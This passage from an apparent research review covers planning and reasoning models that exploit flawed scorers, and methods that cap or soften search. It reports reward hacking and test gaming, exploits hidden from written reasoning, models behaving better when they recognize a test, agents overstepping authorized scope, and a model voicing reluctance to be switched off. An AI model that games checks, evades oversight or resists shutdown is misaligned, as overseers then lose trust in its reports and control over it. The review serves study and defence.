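| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |
| Granular (score) | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |
| Rope (score) | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |

The first four rows give success rates. The last two give a score out of 100 for how closely a pile of particles or a piece of rope matches its goal shape.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator. The gradient planner then performed about as well as the cross-entropy method, using about a tenth of the computing time. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the difference between 98% and 92% on PointMaze is only three attempts. The improvement on Reacher, from 42% to 76%, is unlikely to be due to chance.

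The repair is limited because the training covers only small changes to recorded states and actions, while the planner can move much further away. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed larger changes, of at least half the typical spread of the latent states, planning sometimes got much worse, perhaps because the altered states no longer represented the same scene.

Online training did not narrow the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation will not make gradient-based planning work unless the optimization problem also becomes smoother. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a short round of training, which used only 500 planned trajectories for PointMaze. Success on PointMaze rose by 20 percentage points even though the gap did not shrink, so the size of the gap only partly predicts whether a plan will work.

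### Longer planning horizons

A longer horizon lets the planner consider more future steps, but later predictions build on more earlier ones. *HaM-World* (2026) tests this trade-off with a cross-entropy planner that maximizes predicted rewards plus an estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon. It changes only the horizon and keeps the trained world models fixed. The table gives returns, the total reward from the simulator.

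| Task | Return at horizon 6 (default) | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at horizon 20 | Change from 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up a pole) | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher (touch a target) | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |

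On Cartpole and Cheetah, the return rose and then fell as the planning horizon grew. On Finger, planning 20 steps ahead severely hurt performance and took more than three times as long.

Growing prediction errors are a likely cause. On Finger, the squared error of the predicted latent state rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20, and the model had trained on sequences of only eight steps. *HaM-World* describes two ways repeated prediction can fail. Different plans can lead to nearly the same predicted state, which leaves the planner with no basis for choosing among them, much as in Nau's games. The predictions can also drift outside the training data, where the reward estimates are unreliable.

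A weaker search could also lower the return, because the planner had a fixed number of candidates and a longer plan contains more actions to choose. But this was probably not the main problem, because Cheetah's return should then have fallen more than Finger's. Cheetah has six controls and Finger has two, so a 20-step plan contains 120 numbers for Cheetah and 40 for Finger.

The paper also shows that if every candidate's score is within ε of its true value, the highest-scoring candidate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the winner's true value is at least its score minus ε, its score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and the best candidate's score is at least its true value minus ε. The bound holds for any number of candidates, so strong search would be safe if ε were small for every plan the search could reach, but a small average error on recorded data doesn't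 guarantee that.

The world models' rankings of action sequences were far from perfect even over short horizons. HaM-World and an earlier model, TD-MPC2, scored the same 64 action sequences from each of 600 starting situations. HaM-World's top choice was the best sequence 33% of the time and TD-MPC2's was 15% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random choice.

### A bound on planning errors

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, relate the training error of a JEPA to the quality of its plans. They define *regret* as the chance of reaching the goal with the best possible actions minus the chance with the planned ones. For a plan of T steps, their theorem states that average regret is at most

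2TC√R,

where R is the world model's training error for the worst action and C is a constant that depends on how common different states are. The theorem assumes that each action has one definite outcome in each state and that the planner finds the sequence with the smallest predicted distance.

If C were 1 and R were 0.0001, the upper bound on regret would be 0.2 for a ten-step plan and 1 for a 50-step plan. Regret cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound would rule nothing out at 50 steps. Keeping the same bound for a plan twice as long requires a quarter of the training error. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not show that regret must grow with the horizon.

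The theorem also needs an extra condition. R measures predictions that start from real states, but from the second step on, a planner feeds the model's own predictions back into it. A model could be almost perfect on every real state and badly wrong on a state that differs slightly from all of them. A low R would then place no limit on the regret of a two-step plan.

The missing condition is a limit on how much the model magnifies small differences. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. After T steps, the total is at most

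ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With L = 1, this is 20ε after 20 steps, the linear growth in the theorem. With L = 1.2 it is about 187ε, while with L = 0.8 it never exceeds 5ε. How fast errors grow therefore depends on the model. In the *HaM-World* comparison, TD-MPC2's error on Finger rose only from 3.48 to 3.90 between 3 and 20 steps, although it started higher.

Cui and colleagues also tested a world model on PushT. Its success rate was 64% at a horizon of 25 steps, 25% at 50 and 7% at 75. This decline fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because longer tasks can be harder even with a perfect model. Combining information from two layers of the encoder raised the rates to 75%, 33% and 14%, so a better representation helped but did not prevent the decline.

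### Better predictions and worse plans

A low training error is not enough to identify a good model for planning. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce results from LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns directly from images. In the task, TwoRoom, an agent must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes for each type of goal. The table gives one-step error relative to the error from predicting that nothing moves (lower is better).

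| World model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original LeWorldModel | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Planners using more accurate models were more successful on nearby goals. On distant goals, the planner using the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. With 50 steps, planners using the two more accurate models finished further from the goal on average than an agent taking random actions. Tripling the number of steps helped the planner with the least accurate model much more than the others, which suggests that the others were moving in the wrong direction or overshooting, not just running out of time.

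The planner looked the same distance ahead in every case and only the distance to the goal changed, so this was not a test of deeper search. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to choose more extreme actions, but did not test this. The two accurate models also used three past frames as input while the other used one, and each model was trained only once. The distant goals came from recordings in which the original controller had run out of time, so they may be unusual. The result is a good reason not to choose a world model by its one-step error alone, but it does not show that accurate prediction makes planning worse.

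### Short plans from a good starting point

Gradient-based planning can work well when it makes only small changes to sensible plans. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with a *policy*, a network that proposes actions directly. The policy proposes five three-step sequences, the planner adjusts each one once, and the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence. The score includes a small penalty for plans on which the system's value estimates disagree.

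This takes 15 calls to the world model for each decision. MPPI, a sampling-based planner related to the cross-entropy method, takes 9,216. Spieler and Behnke compared the two using the same trained models from a system called BMPC, on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Policy with no search | MPPI | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 706 | 711 | 725 |
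| HumanoidBench (return) | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| Meta-World (success) | 83% | 58% | 79% |

On HumanoidBench, the short gradient search doubled the policy's average return. These returns come from the simulator rather than the world model, so the gains are real, and any exploitation of the world model was too small to cancel them. The comparison does not measure how far the planner's predictions were from the actual results.

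On Meta-World, which tests robot manipulation, both planners did worse than the policy with no search. Each task had only three training runs, so the 25-point drop under MPPI amounts to about 6 runs out of 24. The drop may be due to chance, but even a three-step search does not always improve on a good policy.

The results depended heavily on the search's starting point. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy with 512 random action sequences, each adjusted five times, the return on a humanoid running task fell from 531 to 7. The policy alone achieved 458. The larger search may have exploited errors in the model, or it may just have failed to find a good plan among so many possible movements. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC also did worse than MPPI, averaging 433 against 657 on DeepMind Control.

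In further tests, longer horizons and more adjustments lowered returns in some environments. Spieler and Behnke think an inaccurate world model may be the reason, especially when the horizon is longer than in training, and they suggest adapting these settings during use. Their results are compatible with the growing gap in PointMaze, because one gradient step from a trained policy's proposal stays close to familiar behaviour, while 100 steps from a random sequence can end almost anywhere.

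### Wrong predictions and wrong objectives

A formula separates the planner's two possible faults, a wrong prediction and a wrong objective. Let C be the cost that the planner minimizes and C* the cost that people care about. Let ŝ be the predicted outcome and s the real one. Then

C*(s) − C(ŝ) = [C(s) − C(ŝ)] + [C*(s) − C(s)].

The left side is how much worse the plan turns out than the planner's score indicated. The first bracket is the error due to prediction, which the model-simulator gap measures. The second is the error due to the objective.

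Agrawal and colleagues isolate the first bracket by using the same encoder, goal image and distance in the model and the simulator. Suppose the encoder could not distinguish a T-shaped block from the same block upside down. A plan that left the block upside down could then have a distance near zero in both the model and the simulator, so there would be no gap even though the plan had failed. The other experiments measure success or reward in the simulator, so their results can also reflect errors in the planner's score, but these experiments do not separate the two brackets.

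Even a simple goal can be hard to express as a distance. In TwoRoom, a goal just behind the wall is physically near but a long walk away. Singh tested whether planners therefore do worse on goals in the other room, using pairs of goals at matched distances. With one model, the planner reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of those in the other. Correcting the scale of the actions shrank this gap from 39 points to 13, and another model showed no clear difference. The first result is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the objective than it would have seemed alone.

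In LeCun's design, the planner would also evaluate the guardrail objectives on predicted outcomes, so prediction errors would affect the guardrails as well as the task. Suppose a guardrail penalizes a robot for moving its arm within 10 centimetres of a person, and the world model overestimates the distance by 15 centimetres for a few unusual movements. A search could choose one of these movements because its predicted penalty is zero. Increasing the penalty would make the search avoid movements that the model correctly predicts to be dangerous, but not these. The experiments on optimizers, adversarial training and horizons suggest ways to reduce this risk, but none of them included a guardrail, so the size of the risk is unknown.

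Even perfect prediction would not fix errors in the guardrail. If the rule only limits how close the robot's arm can get to a person, a robot carrying boiling water could obey it and still scald someone. A better world model might even help the planner find more such loopholes. To test for them, experimenters would need to measure harm separately from the planner's objective as the search gets stronger. The experiments here measure only how well the agent performs its assigned task.

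## Tests of reasoning models given more time to think

Testers give a reasoning model a task with a known exploit, vary how much it reasons, and count how often it uses the exploit. They use this method because a reasoning model usually has no objective they can compute, such as the distance that a planner in a learned world model minimizes, so they can't plot the true reward against the proxy reward as the search grows.

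Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more reasoning could raise or lower this count. If a model cheats on impulse and its reasoning mostly favours what people want, extra thought gives it time to reject the exploit. But if cheating takes planning, more reasoning makes it more likely.

The amount of reasoning is also harder to vary in isolation than the number of candidates in best-of-n. Users typically choose an effort level, and OpenAI offers five for its GPT-6.1 Sol model, from low to max. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka describes such levels as modes that models learn in training. A higher level may therefore change how a model works, and not only for how long, whereas drawing more candidates doesn't change the model.

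### Eight opportunities to cheat

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the service more often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of a missing article |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
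| Sales | Reaching the sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard programming problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picking a harmful or unwanted action that the prompt links to high reward |

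Some of these exploits require more reasoning than others. In the data-entry setting, the model has to infer how little the automatic check covers. In the multiple-choice settings, the prompt reveals the exploit. The programming settings allow three attempts and show the model the expected outputs after each failure, so it can pass the faulty test by writing the expected output into its code.

Some of the counted cases are not clearly cheating. In the sales setting, the model is $45,000 short of its quota and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. The prompt makes the quota the top priority but also includes an instruction to "avoid" discounts over 10%, so a model that records a sale with a 21% discount may simply have weighed the two instructions badly. The team acknowledges that its settings may contain ambiguities, but notes that in most of them at least one model rarely games the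 task.

### Low effort against high effort

The team compared low and high effort in six models. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. For Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI models, it meant the developers' own "low" and "high" settings.

All six models gamed more at high effort, on average across the eight settings, though the error bars overlapped for three of the models. Overlapping error bars do not rule out a real difference, and if effort had no effect, the chance of all six averages rising would be 1 in 64. The increase was largest in the OpenAI models.

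The effect varied a lot across models and settings, though. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. A different mix of settings could therefore shrink or reverse the average effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the average effect weakly positive, which seems right.

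The Claude models gamed least of all the models tested, but each had its highest or joint-highest rate of gaming with reasoning turned off. Perhaps a little reasoning is enough for a model to catch an impulsive exploit, and a lot of reasoning leads it to exploits it would otherwise have missed. The team suggests only that the models may treat no reasoning as a different kind of task from brief reasoning. Either way, an operator who wants less gaming can't assume that the lowest reasoning setting is best.

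When the data-entry prompt told models to skip any impossible task, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. Warnings against the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but helped much less with the programming problems. The team notes that such warnings would probably work less well in real use, because an operator would have to know the exploit beforehand.

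### The larger effect of reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a much clearer effect of training. The increases of 32% to 170% in the four pairs of open-weight models are relative, so a 100% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 20%. The average increase was 43% in the settings without programming and 301% in the programming settings, where gaming roughly quadrupled. The developers had trained all the models on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, so the models may have learned to exploit such checks during training. They may also have learned a style of reasoning that leads to exploits, even if they never used one in training. The team could not tell these explanations apart.

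In three of the pairs, only the later model was a reasoning model, so part of the increase may come from thinking longer rather than from training. Some of the earlier models also could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

The fourth pair, two versions of OLMo, is a cleaner comparison because both versions write out their reasoning. It showed the smallest increase, 32%. But the earlier version had learned to reason by imitating text from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. If it also learned gaming from that text, 32% understates the effect.

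Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools over many steps, supports the link. On identical tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, showed substantially more gaming than its sibling DeepSeek-V3.

A model with this training may also guide its search with its own estimate of the score. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. According to OpenAI, unfinished versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. Long reasoning in such a model resembles best-of-n more closely than it first appears, because the model can compare its options by the score it expects each to get. The proxy is then the model's guess about what the grader rewards, which testers cannot measure directly.

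*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an environment in which a hint shows which answer will earn the reward. A model checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an earlier checkpoint or the released o3. It did not follow the hint when the label was negative, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It also exploited increasingly difficult hints, including one written in an obscure programming language. More reasoning could let a model like this find exploits that a shorter search would miss.

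### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate without any exploit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens. They built their own tasks because standard arithmetic benchmarks did not show the effect.

The simplest tests are counting questions with distractions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask for the number of fruits. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability distractions and improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code.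 In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every detail in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer and then returning to the distractions.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

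Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the "natural" version, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. Only the controlled version is good evidence that length causes errors. In the natural version, a model may write more because it is confused, and its longest answer would then be the worst even if cutting it short would not have helped. Accuracy often fell more steeply with length in the natural version. With five distractions, for example, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, a pattern that did not appear when the team set the amount of reasoning. On logic puzzles, all three models examined closely in the paper got worse with length in the natural version, while the controlled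 results were mixed.

These failures are different from overoptimization. No proxy reward rose while accuracy fell, and the model gained nothing by miscounting the fruit, so they are not evidence that a longer search finds more exploits. They still give an operator another reason to limit reasoning on easy questions.

### What models write about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. In a typical question from one set, the model reads that its developers will unplug it now that they have built a better assistant, and it must say whether it is okay with that.

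As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at 71–72%. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its own survival when it answered without reasoning, but after long reasoning it often described a reluctance to stop existing, while questioning whether this feeling was real or simulated.

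The drop of 13 percentage points is large, but Gema and colleagues chose to analyse this set because it showed a clear trend. Most results on the other sets were flat or noisy, and with so many combinations of model and question set, a few trends could appear by chance. The answers are also only statements chosen from two options. A model that writes about reluctance for several pages may then pick the option that fits what it has just written, which would not show that it would resist being switched off.

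Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths. A developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed how differently it answers after long reasoning.

### Shortcuts that save thought

A model that already knows an exploit doesn't need extra thought to use it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In one programming task, the checker accepted any program that contained the word "else".

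The models learned to use these loopholes while still writing out normal-looking solutions. With the first loophole, a model might make a "mistake" near the end that led to the number in the prompt. With the second, a model would work through a counting problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of its answer.

TRACE is a method designed to detect when a model earns reward through a loophole instead of solving the task. It cuts the written reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records the average reward. A model that solves the task usually needs most of its reasoning to answer correctly, while one that uses a loophole can earn the reward after very little reasoning, however long its full reasoning is.

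The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. If a cheating model's average reward climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the first tenth of its reasoning and then stays there, its score is about 0.86. If an honest model's average reward stays at 0.1 for the first four-fifths and then climbs steadily to 0.9, its score is 0.18. The method flags an answer if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

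In one mathematics test, TRACE reached an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) of almost 1, the maximum, while a language model that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In the matching programming test, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model less than 0.1. Neither the length of the written reasoning nor the KL divergence from the original model revealed the cheating. KL divergence rose in much the same way in honest and cheating models, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' warning that it is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of optimization.

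Capping such a model's reasoning would remove the honest work and leave the shortcut. If the cheating model in the example had to stop after a fifth of its reasoning, it would still earn 0.9, while the honest model would earn 0.1. Learned shortcuts could explain the high gaming rates of the Claude models with no reasoning, though no one has shown that they do.

The loopholes in the experiment were unusually easy to learn. They were simple, and in most of the tests every training problem contained one, so the models had thousands of chances to learn them. The two results are compatible because an agent may need a great deal of reasoning to find an unfamiliar flaw in a test, but almost none to use an exploit that training has already rewarded.

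### Cheating by deployed models

In one of the first widely cited cases, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) had reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, play chess as agents. Thaman reports that the models showed behaviour resembling specification gaming, exploiting the set-up in ways that went against the purpose of the game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that this was a single toy setting. It shows that reasoning models can look for a way around a hard task, but one game is a weak basis for estimating how often they do so or how much longer thought contributes.

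The cases from 2026 involve much more capable models and more realistic work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, collects many of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks in an early version of a programming benchmark. Cursor, which makes programming software, had a second model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another benchmark. The second model judged that Claude had looked up a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful solutions. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

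Rogero also describes agents escalating in a way that looks like search. An agent that cannot find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code and decode the answers from there. If testers block that route, it may try other commands or look for copies on other sites. A longer run gives an agent time to try more routes, so closing one loophole may only lead it to cheat through another. This reading is plausible, but it combines separate incidents, and Rogero's cases do not include the same agent stopped earlier for comparison.

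The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with consequences for real people and organisations outside the test. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models were off.

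More capable models do not always cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor's data generally showed more cheating by more capable models, except among GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed a similar pattern, except among Claude models, but on SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Thaman and METR found that a model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A new model may therefore look more honest on an old benchmark only because it can now complete the tasks without cheating.

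Developers can also reduce a particular kind of cheating. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The test covers a failure OpenAI already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, but it shows that a more capable model need not overstep more often.

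### Effort, ability, training and test awareness

The counts from deployed models mix several causes, and even an experiment that varies only the effort setting does not fully separate them. One reason is that higher effort can lead an agent to do more of everything. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives agents four hours to improve machine-learning methods. In one group of agents, going from the lowest effort to the highest had these effects on the median run:

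| | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions evaluated | 4 | 16 |
| Lines of code edited | 18 | 246 |
| Output tokens | 11,000 | 109,000 |
| Cost per task | $1.69 | $34.60 |

The share of the agents' submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself, and not just settings such as the training budget, rose from 8% to 64%.

More attempts alone can raise the rate of cheating. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of including an exploit, regardless of how long the model thinks. About 19% of runs with 4 attempts would include at least one exploit, compared with 56% of runs with 16 attempts. A tester who counted the runs containing exploits would see cheating triple, although the model was no more likely to cheat on any given attempt. In this case, limiting the number of attempts would reduce cheating, but limiting the reasoning within each attempt would not.

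It is also easy to confuse a model's ability to find exploits with its inclination to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, that the team fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When asked to look for exploits of new types, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%. An experiment that varies reasoning effort could include the same comparison. If high effort raised the exploit rate only when the prompt asked for exploits, extra thought would be improving the model's ability to find them without making it more inclined to use them unprompted.

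Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably settle the matter. Developers of most leading models show only a summary of it or nothing. Even full reasoning can mislead. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports programming experiments in which models submitted code with an exploit that they left out of their reasoning or presented there as legitimate.

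Another complication is that models increasingly recognize tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then added one sentence telling them that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. On an ordinary programming task without such an obvious trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the grading.

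Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 also found signs of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded in 43% of the audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

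Test awareness could hide or reverse an effect of reasoning effort. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it does not recognize a test and 7% when it does, and that longer thought makes recognition more likely. If the model recognizes 20% of tests at low effort and 60% at high effort, its measured cheating rate falls from about 29% to 18%. In real work, it would cheat 34% of the time at either setting. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but the team saw only part of their reasoning, and newer models are better at recognizing tests. The same experiment on a 2026 model could therefore seem to show that more thought reduces cheating when more thought only helps the model recognize the test.

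## Capping or softening the search

A developer who cannot fix a flawed scorer can still limit how hard the system searches against it. Researchers have tested limits on the number of candidates, on how strictly the system picks the top-scoring one, on how far selection may move outputs from the base distribution, and on how many steps ahead a planner looks. Nearly all of these limits must be tuned, and tuning them well takes some knowledge of the true reward.

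### Finding the turning point

The simplest limit is a cap on n, ideally set at the turning point, where the true reward stops rising. The proxy reward alone can't locate that point. If the top-scoring 1% of letters to the landlord were brilliant instead of being exploits, every proxy score and the curve of proxy reward against n would stay the same, but the best cap would rise from 17 candidates to as many as the operator could generate. The amount of preference data used to train the scorer suggests how the cap should grow, but not what it should be, so somebody has to judge some of the outputs.

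Khalaf and colleagues turn such judgements into a cap with an algorithm called HedgeTune. The operator collects a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, and replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 to 1. The algorithm then finds the n at which the average of

r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1)

over the sample is zero, where r(u) is the true reward. This average is the slope of the expected true reward as n grows. The middle factor is positive for outputs ranked above e^(−1/n) and negative for the rest. At n = 17 the boundary is at the 94th percentile, so the formula asks whether the top 6% are good enough to justify one more candidate.

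The labelling happens once, before deployment. Where human judgement costs too much, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a strong language model or an expensive reward model as the judge, though the judge's errors then affect the cap. The sample must also contain the rare exploits, which random checks tend to miss, or HedgeTune will not stop the search before it reaches them.

Even a well-measured cap is an average over prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that an operator may be unable to find the turning point for any particular prompt. HedgeTune also relies on a single turning point, and could settle on the wrong one if there are several.

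### Choosing less strictly

Soft best-of-n keeps a large pool of candidates but does not always return the one with the highest score. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). For three candidates with scores of 0, 1 and 2, setting λ to 1 gives them chances of 9%, 24% and 67%. Setting λ to 0 makes all candidates equally likely, which is the same as using the base model without search, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

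HedgeTune can also set λ. Raising λ increases the true reward as long as higher-ranked outputs tend to be truly better among those the system currently returns. Even a weak correlation is enough, but once it reaches zero, raising λ further stops helping.

Unlike best-of-n, softening depends on the scale of the scores and not only on their order. If the three types of letter in the earlier example have proxy rewards of 0 for ordinary letters, 1 for good ones and 2 for exploits, then with a very large pool the best possible λ gives an expected true reward of only about 0.17, compared with 0.55 for the best of 17. An exploit outscores a good letter by as much as a good letter outscores an ordinary one, so any λ that makes good letters more likely makes exploits more likely by a larger factor. If the operator first converts the scores to ranks, as HedgeTune does, good letters and exploits are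 close together near the top, and the best λ gives about 0.53.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random: one, plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It efficiently approximates the distribution that gives the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. That distribution multiplies every output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λ × score), and sampling from it directly is impractical for a language model. When scores are converted to ranks, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average proxy reward with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence. The distribution it approximates is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so an operator can imitate different strengths of training by changing μ, without retraining the model. Choosing n at random does not in itself protect against over-optimization.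 In the letter example, the true reward under Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.53 with an average of 17 candidates, then declines as it does under best-of-n.

In a constructed test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy and true rewards agree except among the top scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the disagreement covered the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved a 10% higher true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. They then ran a gold-model experiment with small proxies of 44 million parameters. Whenever the gold reward rose and then fell, each of the three methods had a setting that avoided the decline. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best λ was 0, meaning no search. The team chose these settings using the gold reward, so the experiment shows what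 a well-placed limit can achieve, but an operator with few labels may place the limit less well.

Robots that choose among sampled movements are a harder case because they have two goals, staying safe and finishing the task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested soft selection among 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both goals under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the mitigation as modest.

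### Separating computation from selection pressure

In best-of-n, the same number decides how many outputs the system examines and how strongly it favours the top ones. Huang and colleagues analysed what this costs. Their bound uses the scorer's typical error ε, measured on the base model's own outputs, and the *coverage* C, which describes how rare good answers are. If 2% of the base model's answers are good, then C is 50 for the goal of always returning one of those. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of that goal by at most

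C/n + ε√n.

The first part of the bound reflects the risk that the pool contains no good answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second part reflects the damage from scoring errors. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so the average squared error on the outputs it returns is at most n times ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest, at 0.19, with about 160 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, it rises to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

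Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss can grow like ε√n in the worst case, meaning that for each n, some combination of model and scorer produces a loss this large. Not every scorer has a critical n. If the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, best-of-n performance never declines as n grows. But an operator who knows only the scorer's average error cannot rule out a decline.

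Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each output's base probability by

max(0, (score − t) / β).

The operator chooses β, and the program sets the threshold t so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below t never appear. Above t, the multiplier grows in proportion to the margin, up to a maximum that depends on β and not on n. (Quantilizers also cap the multiplier, by a different rule.)

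This formula gives the best trade-off between proxy reward and a penalty on *χ² divergence*, which is half the average of (multiplier − 1)² over the base distribution. Squaring makes the penalty grow quickly for large multipliers. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, making some very rare outputs a million times likelier gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but a χ² divergence of about 500. The penalty therefore most strongly limits increases in the probability of very rare outputs, where a small average error is the weakest evidence of the scorer's accuracy.

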